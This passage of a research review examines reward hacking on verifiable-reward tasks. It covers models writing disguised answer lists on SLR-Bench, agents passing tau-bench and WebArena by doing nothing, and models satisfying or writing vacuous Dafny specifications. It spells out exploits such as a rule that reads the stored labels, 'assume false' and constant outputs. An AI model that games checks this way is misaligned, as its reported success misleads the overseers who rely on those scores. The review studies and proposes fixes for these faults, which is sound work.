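The July 2026 version of the leaderboard weakens the general claim. Its 56 entries, some of which are the same model at different levels of effort, contain 1,143 shortcuts. OpenAI's models, including the open-weight ones, wrote 97 per cent of them, and the older o3 Mini wrote 140. Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and the two largest Qwen-3.5 models wrote none, and Gemini 3 Flash found correct rules for 80.8 per cent of the tasks, nearly as many as GPT-5. Since RLVR is common, several of these models were probably trained with it too. GPT-5.4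 Mini also wrote none, so whatever produced the lists in GPT-5-mini was absent or much weaker in this later model.

Model families also differ on other tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning. When they trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

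Nobody appears to have independently replicated the renaming results or published a reply to them. *ReaComp* (2026) uses SLR-Bench for another purpose. It had language models write a dedicated search program, which solved 30 to 50 per cent of the hardest tasks, those on levels 16 to 20. One method that relied on repeated attempts by a language model solved almost none of them.

### Two training runs that differ only in the check

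The best evidence that the check can cause the behaviour comes from a training experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The researchers trained one open model with 7 billion parameters, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, twice on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, once with the reward from the original check and once with the reward from the renaming check. They measured both rewards, each out of 10, throughout each run.

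When the original check was the reward, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score from the original check kept rising while the score from the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. If each list earned all 10 points under the original check and none under the renaming check, about 35 per cent of the model's answers were lists by then. When the renaming check was the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

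These are single runs, and another random seed could change the result, as it did for Rai and colleagues. But this gap is large, grew steadily and appeared in the quantity that training was raising. The main uncertainty is whether the result extends to other models and tasks, since the researchers tried only one small model and one kind of task.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why lists spread on hard tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, of which seven give a wrong rule and one gives a list. Under the original check, the list has an advantage of +2.65 and the other attempts have −0.38, so training makes lists more likely. Under the renaming check, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. If all eight attempts at an easy task pass the original check, a list among them has no advantage over the real rules.

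Listing the answers is also a single habit that works on every task in the benchmark, like the exploits that Egashira and colleagues' models learned. But training can reinforce even a general habit only after it appears in some attempt. In an earlier experiment, Helff and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO and the benchmark's first judge. They stopped at level 7 because the model's reward collapsed. A disguised list would have passed that judge on every level, so the model had apparently not found this exploit.

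### Does a list break the instructions?

A list clearly fails the purpose of the task, which is to work out what the eastbound trains have in common. It is less clear whether it breaks the instructions as written. According to the prompt in *SLR*, a train's direction depends on its composition, and the model must give a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.` that uses only the listed predicates, such as `has_car` and `car_color`, and separates the two groups perfectly. The model is also told to aim for the shortest such rule.

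A plain list breaks these instructions because it has no body. A disguised list has the required form, uses a listed predicate and separates the trains, and the prompt doesn't forbid naming a particular car. When there are many trains, a disguised list fails to meet the request for a short rule, since 16 eastbound trains need 16 conditions. But with only one eastbound train, it needs a single condition, `has_car(T,car0)`, while the intended rule needs two, one to pick out a car and one to give its colour. The disguised list is then the shortest rule that meets the other written requirements. Models almost never used it on those small tasks, which suggests that they generally understood the intended task.

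*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* suggests that the disguised form may reflect pressure to conceal the exploit. The required format is a simpler explanation. The code for the first judge, which Helff published in *VerifiableRewardsForScalableLogicalReasoning* in 2025, extracts only clauses that contain `:-`, so a plain list scores zero and a disguised one gets full marks. A model that listed trains and followed the format would produce the disguised version even without pressure to conceal anything.

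In the results that Helff and colleagues published using that first judge, GPT-5-nano scored 10 per cent on medium tasks and 2 per cent on hard ones. The token count and cost match those in the later study, so the answers were probably the same. If so, the first judge gave almost no credit for the lists, most of which must have been in a form that it rejected. The later study used a more permissive check, and its count of 368 is the number of answers that this check would have wrongly rewarded.

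The same research group has interpreted such answers in two ways. In the earlier paper, Helff and colleagues described rules that name particular objects as a failure of abstraction, found mainly in small models that were copying from the prompt. The later paper classifies them as reward hacking rather than a failure of understanding. Each interpretation could be right for different models. GPT-5-mini found real rules for most tasks, so it clearly could form them, but the renaming test cannot show why a model wrote a list on a particular task.

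### Lists that survive renaming

The renaming check removes the reward for using names, but it doesn't require a general rule. A list can instead describe each eastbound train by its attributes. The following example is inferred from the definition of the test, because *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes only lists that use names.

Suppose that each train has one car, and that the hidden rule is "has a red car".

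| Train | Colour | Length | Wall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Long | Full | East |
| 2 | Red | Short | Railing | East |
| 3 | Blue | Long | Railing | West |
| 4 | Green | Short | Full | West |

A model could answer that a train is eastbound if it has a long red car with a full wall or a short red car with a railing. This answer describes trains 1 and 2 completely and classifies all four trains correctly. It contains no names, so renaming doesn't affect it, and it earns full reward. The same trick works on any task in which no westbound train fits the full description of an eastbound one.

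Testing on new trains would expose the list. Five colours, two lengths and two kinds of wall give 20 possible cars, four of them red, and the list accepts only two of those four. If every red car is equally likely, one new eastbound train has a one-half chance of exposing the list, and ten have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance. On harder tasks, a single new train would usually be enough. Five cars with just these three attributes can form 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different trains, and a list of 16 descriptions covers almost none of them.

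Making new trains would take very little work, because the program that created the task still has the hidden rule and can label any number of them. The reward would then compare the model's rule with a semantic program on states the model had not seen.

The labelled trains may not determine the rule. In the sample task in AIML-TUDA's *OlmoLogic 7B Think*, the eastbound train has a long red car and the westbound train has a short blue one. The page gives "has a red car" as a valid answer, but "has a long car" fits just as well and is equally short. If the hidden rule was about colour, a test on new trains would penalise a model that chose length, although nothing in the task favoured colour.

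SLR-Bench partly avoids this on its first five levels, where eastbound and westbound trains differ only in the attributes that the rule uses. From level 6 the trains are random, and it takes more of them to exclude other rules. A wrong rule with a 50% chance of classifying each train correctly has a 1 in 64 chance of fitting the six trains on level 6, and about a 1 in 4 billion chance of fitting the 32 on level 20. The higher levels also have far more possible rules, so some ambiguity may remain, but new trains should be a fairer test there than on level 6. Most of the shortcuts also occur on the higher levels.

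Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark called Hero's Journey with this problem in mind. A model reads accounts of past adventures and has to work out, for example, which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. The accounts always vary enough for the model to recover the hidden rule. If they showed only that a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon and a captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one, the model could not tell whether class or role determines the colour. The benchmark therefore includes cases that change one attribute and keep the other the same. The model then faces guardians that were not in the accounts, so listing past cases does not help. It could still try every weapon in turn, but the score takes efficiency into account.

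Another remedy is to reward short rules, since a list of descriptions is long. The Darmstadt laboratory did this when it trained OlmoLogic, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the renaming check and a bonus for simplicity. OlmoLogic scored 45.1 on SLR-Bench, while the standard Olmo 3 model of the same size scored 15.1. It also scored about five points higher on average on other logic tests. It had about twice as many training steps as the standard model, so the new tasks and reward may not account for the whole gain. But the renaming check did not prevent the model from learning to find rules.

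However, the bonus is a weak defence against lists of attributes. A rule that classifies every train correctly earns at least 9.5 points, however long it is, while a rule that makes any mistake earns at most 9. If an attempt finds the short rule, it earns slightly more than a list, and training favours it. Otherwise a list earns the most, and training reinforces the list. This is most likely to happen on hard tasks, as it was with lists of names.

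New trains and shorter rules would not fix a flaw in the judging code. The code that Helff published in 2025 stores the labels as facts called `pos` and `neg`, then runs the model's rule in the same program. The rule `eastbound(T) :- pos(T).` can therefore look up the answers. Judging from the code, this rule would pass every task, with old names or new, and would also pass on unseen trains if their labels were stored the same way. Because `pos` does not appear in the prompt, a model would have to guess the name or know the code, and there is no report of one doing so. A judge can prevent this by running the rule and recording its verdicts before loading the labels.

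## Software agents: success checked against a stored answer or by code

Software agents carry out natural-language requests on websites and in business systems. They usually leave nothing that a judge could run again, whereas a judge can rerun a rule about trains on new trains. An agent that cancels an airline booking leaves a changed database and a conversation, and the check has to test whether that one result satisfies the request. Two pre-2025 benchmarks, WebArena and tau-bench, introduced checks that researchers still use in original or repaired form. A 2025 audit found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of tau-bench's airline tasks, and later reviews found that both benchmarks also reject correct work.

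### Matching an answer, testing a condition, comparing databases

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on 812 browser tasks, using working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. One task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations, and the check compares the agent's reply with a stored answer, "Samantha Jones". Looser checks accept any reply that contains the stored text, or ask a language model whether the reply means the same thing.

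Other tasks change a site, and the benchmark checks these by running code. One request is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC". The code finds the newest post, then tests whether its address contains `/f/nyc` and its text contains "a car in NYC". It rightly accepts many different posts. The code is a small semantic program for the request, but a weak one, because it would also accept a post that reads "Nobody needs a car in NYC".

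In *τ-Bench*, which the customer-service company Sierra launched in 2024, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change the records of a shop or an airline. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The check compares the whole database at the end with a stored end state. For some tasks, it also looks for required text in the agent's messages.

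### How inaction passes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten benchmarks for agents, mostly ones that leading AI companies had used since January 2024. It scored each against a checklist, giving one point for each item met, and reported experiments measuring the newly found faults. In seven of the ten, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements.

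A check against a correct stored state can still be a poor one, as in the refund request. The ticket is non-refundable, so the agent should look it up and refuse. The reward is 1 if the database matches the stored end state when the agent stops, and 0 otherwise. A proper refusal changes nothing, so the stored end state is identical to the starting state, and any agent that leaves the database unchanged earns the reward, even if it never looks up the ticket.

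| What the agent does | Database at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses | Unchanged | Pass |
| Ends the conversation immediately | Unchanged | Pass |
| Refuses because it wrongly thinks the airline never gives refunds | Unchanged | Pass |
| Promises a refund but never issues one | Unchanged | Pass |
| Cancels the flight and issues the refund | Changed | Fail |

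The task has no required text, so the messages do not affect the result. The check detects one kind of mistake, a forbidden change, and does not show whether an agent that avoided that mistake understood the policy.

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6 per cent of the retail tasks (7 of 115). An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks. Repeating the test does not lower the do-nothing agent's score. A common measure of reliability, pass^k, counts only tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. An agent with an independent one-half chance of passing each task on each attempt has a pass^4 of about 6 per cent, whereas the do-nothing agent scores 38 per cent on the airline tasks for any k.

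WebArena has a smaller version of the same problem. Some of its tasks are impossible, such as finding a contact number that the shop's site does not give, and the agent should answer "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model judging these replies also accepted an empty one, so an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4 per cent of the benchmark. This mattered because early agents scored so low. The percentages published by Zhou and colleagues imply that GPT-4, when told to stop if a task seemed impossible, passed 95 of the 812 tasks, including 28 of the impossible ones.

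The checks on text had other gaps. On tau-bench, an agent that returned all the data passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks, only slightly more than the do-nothing agent, because few tasks relied on text alone. In WebArena, one task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes plus 8, and the judge accepted it. Zhou and colleagues had reported nearly perfect accuracy for this judge in their own tests. Overall, the audit estimated that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent, much less than tau-bench does.

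### When one stored result is too narrow

A check against a stored end state accepts only one final database, so it is fair only if the request has exactly one right outcome. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a method for training agents that use tools, and it uses tau-bench for evaluation. It says that the benchmark's designers wrote each instruction to have only one right outcome under the company's policy.

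Designers can't easily guarantee that a task has only one correct outcome. Suppose a customer asks to move to "an afternoon flight under $200", and two flights qualify. If the stored state has the 2 p.m. flight, an agent that books the 4 p.m. one fails, although the customer has what they asked for. The designers can add a preference for the earliest flight, but they must anticipate every such choice. Code that tests whether the new flight leaves in the afternoon and costs less than $200 would accept both flights.

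The stored state can also be wrong, like the reference queries in BIRD. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university project that evaluates agents, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or wording. The companion page, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists examples such as wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and stored states that include a flight cancellation the policy forbids. An agent can pass that last kind of task only by breaking the policy.

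The 2025 audit missed these faults. It gave tau-bench full marks for having a unique correct end state and verified answers, citing the benchmark's own description of how people had checked the answers. A checklist can reveal a flawed grading method, but someone has to work through a particular task to find a wrong answer in it.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people examine every run by GPT-5.5 that the automatic check had marked as failed. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The agents had a structured memory, and some also had written guidance on how to use the sites. The table gives the number of tasks passed.

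| Agent | Maximum steps | Automatic check | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guidance | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guidance | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The check had missed 9 to 14 successes in each setting, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Some replies were right but in the wrong format, and some agents made the correct change but then stopped in a way the check did not accept. These errors also distorted the measured effect of giving ten extra steps to the agent that had only memory. The automatic check counted six fewer successes with the extra steps, but after the review the difference was one task.

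The reviewers looked only at failures, so they could only raise a score, and the corrected figures may still include runs that passed wrongly. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and likewise found that rule-based checks tend to report too few successes. For web agents, then, wrongly rejected work seems at least as common as wrongly accepted work.

### What the final state leaves out

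WebArena's code checks only the part of a site that the request concerns. If an agent posts the question about New York and also deletes an old post, the code finds the new post and the agent passes. Zhu and colleagues marked WebArena down for this and gave tau-bench credit for comparing the whole database, which would expose such a deletion.

Comparing everything catches unwanted changes but also rejects harmless alternatives, such as the 4 p.m. flight. Testing only the relevant fields allows those alternatives but misses damage elsewhere. A better check would test separately for what must change and what must stay the same. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate apps, has both kinds of test, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

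Even a perfect comparison of the final databases gives little information about how the agent got there. Suppose a policy requires the agent to get the customer's agreement before changing a booking. If the agent makes the change first and the customer happens to agree afterwards, the final database is the same as if the agent had asked first, but the agent took a risk that the policy was meant to prevent. Likewise, if an agent opens another customer's file unnecessarily and the system doesn't record who read what, the final state is the same as if the file had never been opened.

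Designers can sometimes make the order of actions visible in the database. Sierra's newer banking tasks require several steps in sequence, such as finding the right policy, freezing a card, opening a dispute and issuing a temporary credit. Sierra explains that in one such task, skipping a step or doing one out of order leaves the database in the wrong final state. This works only where a later step depends on an earlier one or the database records the sequence. Otherwise, the check also needs a log of the agent's actions.

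The database also doesn't record what the agent told the customer, so checking it would miss an agent that issues the correct refund but says it will arrive tomorrow when it will take ten days. Checks for required text cover only the details someone listed, and Zhu and colleagues note that neither benchmark's text check specifies how to handle negation. A search for "$40" would succeed on the message "Your refund is not $40".

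Judging success by comparing final databases may also affect research on why agents fail. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated the steps in which tau-bench agents changed something from those in which they did not. Each additional mistake in a step that changed something reduced the odds of success by up to 92 per cent on airline tasks and 96 per cent on retail tasks. A 92 per cent reduction in the odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 80 per cent to about 24 per cent. Mistakes in changing records are probably more serious in reality too, but part of the difference comes from the measure, because comparing final databases detects a mistaken lookup only if it leads to a wrong or missing change.

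### The repaired versions

*WebArena Verified*, released in 2025, revises all 812 WebArena tasks. It clarifies ambiguous instructions, corrects mismatched checks and replaces the search for stored text with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a number. For the one baseline agent tested, false negatives fell by about 11 per cent.

ServiceNow's benchmark documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, explains that agents must now reply in a fixed format, stating the kind of operation they performed and giving a status code. An empty reply does not meet this format. An agent that cannot complete a task must choose a specific code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of a general "N/A". It can now lose the point for giving the wrong reason, though the code still doesn't prove that it searched properly.

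*Web$hell* (2026) describes the current scoring as a deterministic check of the final reply and the recorded interactions, and could use 789 of the 812 tasks. Checking the interactions makes the scoring narrow again in some cases. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that the check for some tasks requires a particular request from the browser to the site. An agent that makes the same change through the site's programming interface sends no such request. To compare both kinds of agent, the researchers kept the revised instructions but returned to WebArena's checks of replies and site content where they could.

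Some researchers still use the original version instead of the repaired one. *Secure-CUA* (2026) used 400 of the original tasks with their original checks. Two WebArena scores from the same year may therefore come from different checks and are not directly comparable.

The current version of tau-bench is Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026. It includes more than 75 corrections to tasks, many based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon. The corrections removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous requests and fixed impossible constraints. Sierra's announcement does not compare scores on the older tasks before and after the corrections. According to Sierra, success in the new banking tasks still depends on the correct updates to the database, not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

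Correcting wrong end states does not stop an agent that does nothing from passing tasks where refusal is justified, because the stored states for those tasks were already right. Sierra added telecom tasks in 2025, and *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark's code, describes some in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human. The check requires the transfer as well as the right final state, so an agent that does nothing fails. An airline task could similarly require the agent to look up the ticket before refusing, though the agent might still misread it.

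High scores on tau-bench come mainly from tasks that require action. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80 per cent of the older tasks. If 38 per cent of the airline tasks can still be passed by doing nothing, a model that scores 80 per cent must also pass at least two thirds of the rest. The banking tasks were much harder when they were released. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5 per cent on the first attempt and 9.3 per cent on all four attempts.

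The clearest before-and-after figures in the 2025 audit come from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. One check searched the database's log for a certain command but didn't confirm that the database had run it. Correcting this removed an overestimate of 32.5 per cent. Agents could pass another check with a connection from inside the test network, and their success rates fell by 10 per cent after Zhu and colleagues blocked that route.

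### What is known about training

The auditors wrote the do-nothing agent as a script to test the benchmark. It proves that an agent can pass the check without doing the task, but it was not trained. The CVE-Bench results are stronger evidence because ordinary agents earned undeserved passes there. But those agents had not learned from the faulty check. Their attempts may have been reasonable but unsuccessful, and passed the check by accident.

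As a training reward, the original airline check would meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable. Switching from the GPT-4o agent to the do-nothing agent raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.38, although no customer then gets a booking changed. Whether training would produce a do-nothing agent depends on what the agent can already do. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each task under GRPO and ends four of them without acting. If it should refuse the request and the other four attempts wrongly grant it, the inactive attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If it should grant the request but never handles it correctly, all eight attempts earn 0 and it learns nothing. A weak agent could therefore learn to do nothing in general. Once it sometimes completes the requests it should grant, the rewards for those successes favour acting.

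WebArena's mix of feasible and impossible tasks gives an agent less reason to give up. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it declared 54.9 per cent of the feasible tasks impossible. It got 12 more impossible tasks right than with a prompt without this instruction, but 34 fewer feasible ones. The prompt, not training, caused this behaviour, but a reward based on WebArena's check would on the whole have discouraged it.

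Developers train agents this way. Sierra's current software includes an interface for reinforcement learning and separate sets of tasks for training and testing. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) use coding agents to build copies of real websites. Web agents practise generated tasks on these copies, and a program checks the resulting database. The researchers chose such checks over language-model judges, which they consider unreliable.

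There seems to be no published case of an agent learning through training to do nothing on tau-bench or to exploit WebArena's checks, but the usual evaluations might not reveal one. Gan and colleagues point out that researchers commonly measure the gains from training web agents with the same automatic signals they used during development. A learned exploit would look like progress by those signals. Telling the two apart would require reviewing passed runs as well as failed ones, before and after training.

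## Code checked against formal specifications: when the stated meaning is too weak

A check on a software agent's final database covers one result, but a computer can sometimes prove that a program gives an acceptable output for every possible input. A reward based on such a proof is the strongest kind of program reward because it leaves the learner no untested inputs to exploit. However, the proof relies on a formal specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable, and learners have earned full reward by meeting specifications that required too little.

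### What a verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists mainly of a precondition, marked `requires`, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`, which the output must meet. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers up to n. Its precondition is `n >= -1` and its postcondition is `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`, where s is the output.

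The verifier proves that the postcondition holds for all values of n, whereas a tester would run this program on only a few. The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before every round of a loop. Here the invariant is `s == i * (i - 1) / 2`. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0. Each round adds i to s, which makes s equal to i(i + 1)/2, and then adds 1 to i, so the invariant holds for the new value of i. The loop stops when i reaches n + 1, and the formula then gives n(n + 1)/2, as the postcondition requires.

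Dafny turns steps like these into logical conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, the kind of program SpotIt uses to find separating databases. According to Yan and colleagues, the verifier sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but never accepts an invalid one. A correct program may therefore go unrewarded, but any program that passes meets its specification.

### Why an empty list passes

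Suppose that a learner has to write a program that sorts a list, and that the only postcondition is that the output is in order:

`forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |out| ==> out[i] <= out[j]`

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output list be larger than one that comes after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The verifier will prove that the condition holds for every input, and the program will earn full reward.

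A second postcondition, `multiset(out) == multiset(input)`, requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 2], the first condition accepts infinitely many outputs, including [] and [7]. The second accepts the six orderings of the three numbers. Only [1, 2, 3] meets both. If the second condition compared sets instead of multisets, a program could return [1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2] and still pass, despite losing an item.

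A specification is vacuous if any code meets it. Examples are `ensures true` and `requires false`, which excludes every input and so requires nothing of the program. A specification accepts an input x and an output y if Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y), that is, if the precondition is false for x or the postcondition is true for x and y. "The output is in order" is weak but not vacuous, since it rejects [3, 1].

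Experts can miss a weak specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always meets it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

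### Short programs for weak specifications

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis by Max Tan at MIT, shows what happens when a learner trains on specifications like these. Tan used 618 programming problems and an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each problem had a description in words, a Dafny specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. A program that verified earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1. Everything else earned 0, including any attempt to change the specification or switch off the verifier.

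On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Since programs that only compiled earned 0.1, between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs must have passed verification. Tan then read the outputs that the training software had saved at regular intervals for five held-out problems, and found that they had become short and repetitive.

One problem, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, which the model satisfied by writing `result := 0`. Another, about the area of a farm, came with a helper function that computed `a * b - a - b + 1`. The postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value, and the model called the helper to get it. The table follows the thesis's list of failure types and adds a last column.

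| Failure type | Cause | What the model wrote | Does the program do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition allows wrong results | A constant, or code that does nothing | Usually not |
| Specification leakage | A function in the specification computes or reveals the answer | A call to that function | Yes, if the function is right |
| Optimising for build | Code that only compiles earns 0.1 | Valid code without a proof | Not established |

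Tan calls the first two specification hacking, but they are quite different. Calling the farm helper gives the right area for every input, so the rewarded program was correct. The model avoided working out the calculation itself, which was the point of the exercise, so a trainer who wants to teach programming has reason to object, but somebody who only needs the area of the farm does not. The cowbell program is wrong whenever the real answer is not 0.

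Tan concludes that the verifier was right relative to the specification it received. An output of zero does satisfy a requirement that the result be at least zero. Testing more inputs would not have exposed the cowbell program the way hidden databases expose a constant answer, because the program meets this specification on every input.

Five problems are too few to show how much of the reward came from weak specifications. To get a cleaner set, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection for faithfulness to the description, leakage and difficulty. Tan kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, including 196 of the 677 from the original source. In a new run on the filtered tasks, held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These figures do not measure the earlier hacking either, because the filter also removed easy tasks.

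The thesis then reports an improvement from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, but the figures are not comparable. The first is the final reward of 0.097, which includes the 0.1 for compiling, so a model whose programs all compiled but never verified would have scored slightly higher. The second is the share of held-out tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts, when shown the verifier's error messages after each failure. A fairer starting point is the 5.4 per cent that this model solved before training.

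### A model that writes weak specifications

The model in Tan's experiment could not change the specifications, but Yan and colleagues trained models to write them. Each model received a working program without a specification and had to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. At first, the model earned a reward if its specification compiled and Dafny could prove that the program met it.

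The models learned to leave out anything hard to prove. One specification consisted of statements such as `-1.111 == -1.111` and `"abc" == "abc"`. Another contained `rpn[i].Number? || true`, where `||` means "or", so the statement is true whatever `rpn[i]` is.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. Dafny has to prove two implications:

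1. Reference precondition ⇒ new precondition. The new specification must cover every input that the reference covers.
2. Reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition). On those inputs, any output that the new specification accepts must also be acceptable under the reference.

Suppose the reference for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A specification that also requires the output to contain the same items as the input passes the second check. `ensures true` is too weak and fails, because an output can meet it without being in order. The second check is not enough by itself, because the postcondition `false` implies every other statement and would pass. Dafny rejects specifications that are too strong for the code at the earlier stage, and this rules out `false` because no program that returns a result can meet it.

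The table gives results on 512 held-out programs as percentages of each model's first attempts. "Examples" means training on worked examples only, before reinforcement learning.

| Model size | Verified: examples | Verified: first reward | Verified: added reward | As strong: examples | As strong: first reward | As strong: added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 | 92.8 | 65.8 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
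| 1.5B | 41.6 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 55.3 |

With the first reward, the smallest model went from verifying a third of its specifications to almost all of them, but the number as strong as the reference barely rose. Assuming that every specification as strong as the reference also verified, these specifications fell from 54 to 22 per cent of the smallest model's verified output, and from 54 to 40 per cent of the largest model's. At every model size, the added reward reduced the number of specifications that verified but increased the number that were as strong as the reference.

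One example is a program that searches a square grid for a princess. The reference specification requires the grid to contain a princess and the result to be her position. The model trained on the first reward produced a specification that requires only that each coordinate of the result lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, which allows any cell. The model trained on the added reward produced one that also covers grids without a princess. It says that if the result is (−1, −1), there is no princess, and if neither coordinate is −1, she is in that cell. As printed, this specification still has a gap, because neither condition applies to a result such as (−1, 0).

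The implication checks are limited by the reference specification. A specification as strong as the reference earns the full reward, so training does not reward the model for improving it further.

### Using wrong outputs as tests

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference in the reward with input-output pairs that the program cannot produce. It uses a language model to generate inputs, runs the program on them to get the real outputs, and then uses a language model to generate plausible wrong outputs. A good specification should reject every pair with a wrong output.

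They call a specification complete if it accepts only behaviour that the program can produce. (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a similar property "sound" and uses "complete" for the reverse.) Verification cannot establish completeness, because it proves only that the specification accepts the program's real outputs. The share of wrong pairs that a specification rejects gives an estimate of its completeness.

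Their main example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The table shows three specifications, each adding a condition to the one before. The first two apply only to non-empty lists.

| Input | Real output | Wrong output | At least as large as every item | Also an item in the list | Also −1 for an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
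| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Reward | | | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |

The reward has four stages. A specification earns 0.05 if the software can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. Only a specification that verifies can earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the wrong outputs it rejects.

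Huang and colleagues give a reward of 0 to trivial specifications such as `ensures true`. Without this rule, `ensures true` would verify and earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20, so training would favour the vacuous answer. A less obvious trivial specification, such as one that only requires a list's length to be at least zero, might get past the rule, but it would reject no wrong outputs and would earn at most 0.50.

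They also give 0 to any answer that alters the program or contains an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier treat a claim as true without proof. After `assume false`, the verifier can prove anything, so its verdict no longer shows whether the program meets its specification.

Huang and colleagues trained on 4,389 programs, starting from models that Yan and colleagues had released, and tested on 232 longer programs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of wrong outputs that the specifications rejected rose from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent, while training with a reward like Yan and colleagues' gave 17.6 per cent. The share of specifications that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4 per cent. These first-attempt results are low because the test programs contain several methods that call one another. Dafny verifies each call using only the called method's specification, so a weak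 specification for one method can make another impossible to verify. This is probably why rewarding stronger specifications also helped more programs verify.

They then removed parts of the reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Verified, % | Wrong outputs rejected, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4.42 | 22.24 |
| Without the wrong-output tests | Below 4.42 | 19.11 |
| Without verification | Below 1.72 | 29.42 |
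| No reinforcement learning | 1.72 | 17.80 |

When the model was trained without verification, its specifications rejected the most wrong outputs but passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. The tests contain only wrong outputs, so a specification that rejects every output gets a perfect score. Verification penalises this because the specification has to accept the program's real outputs.

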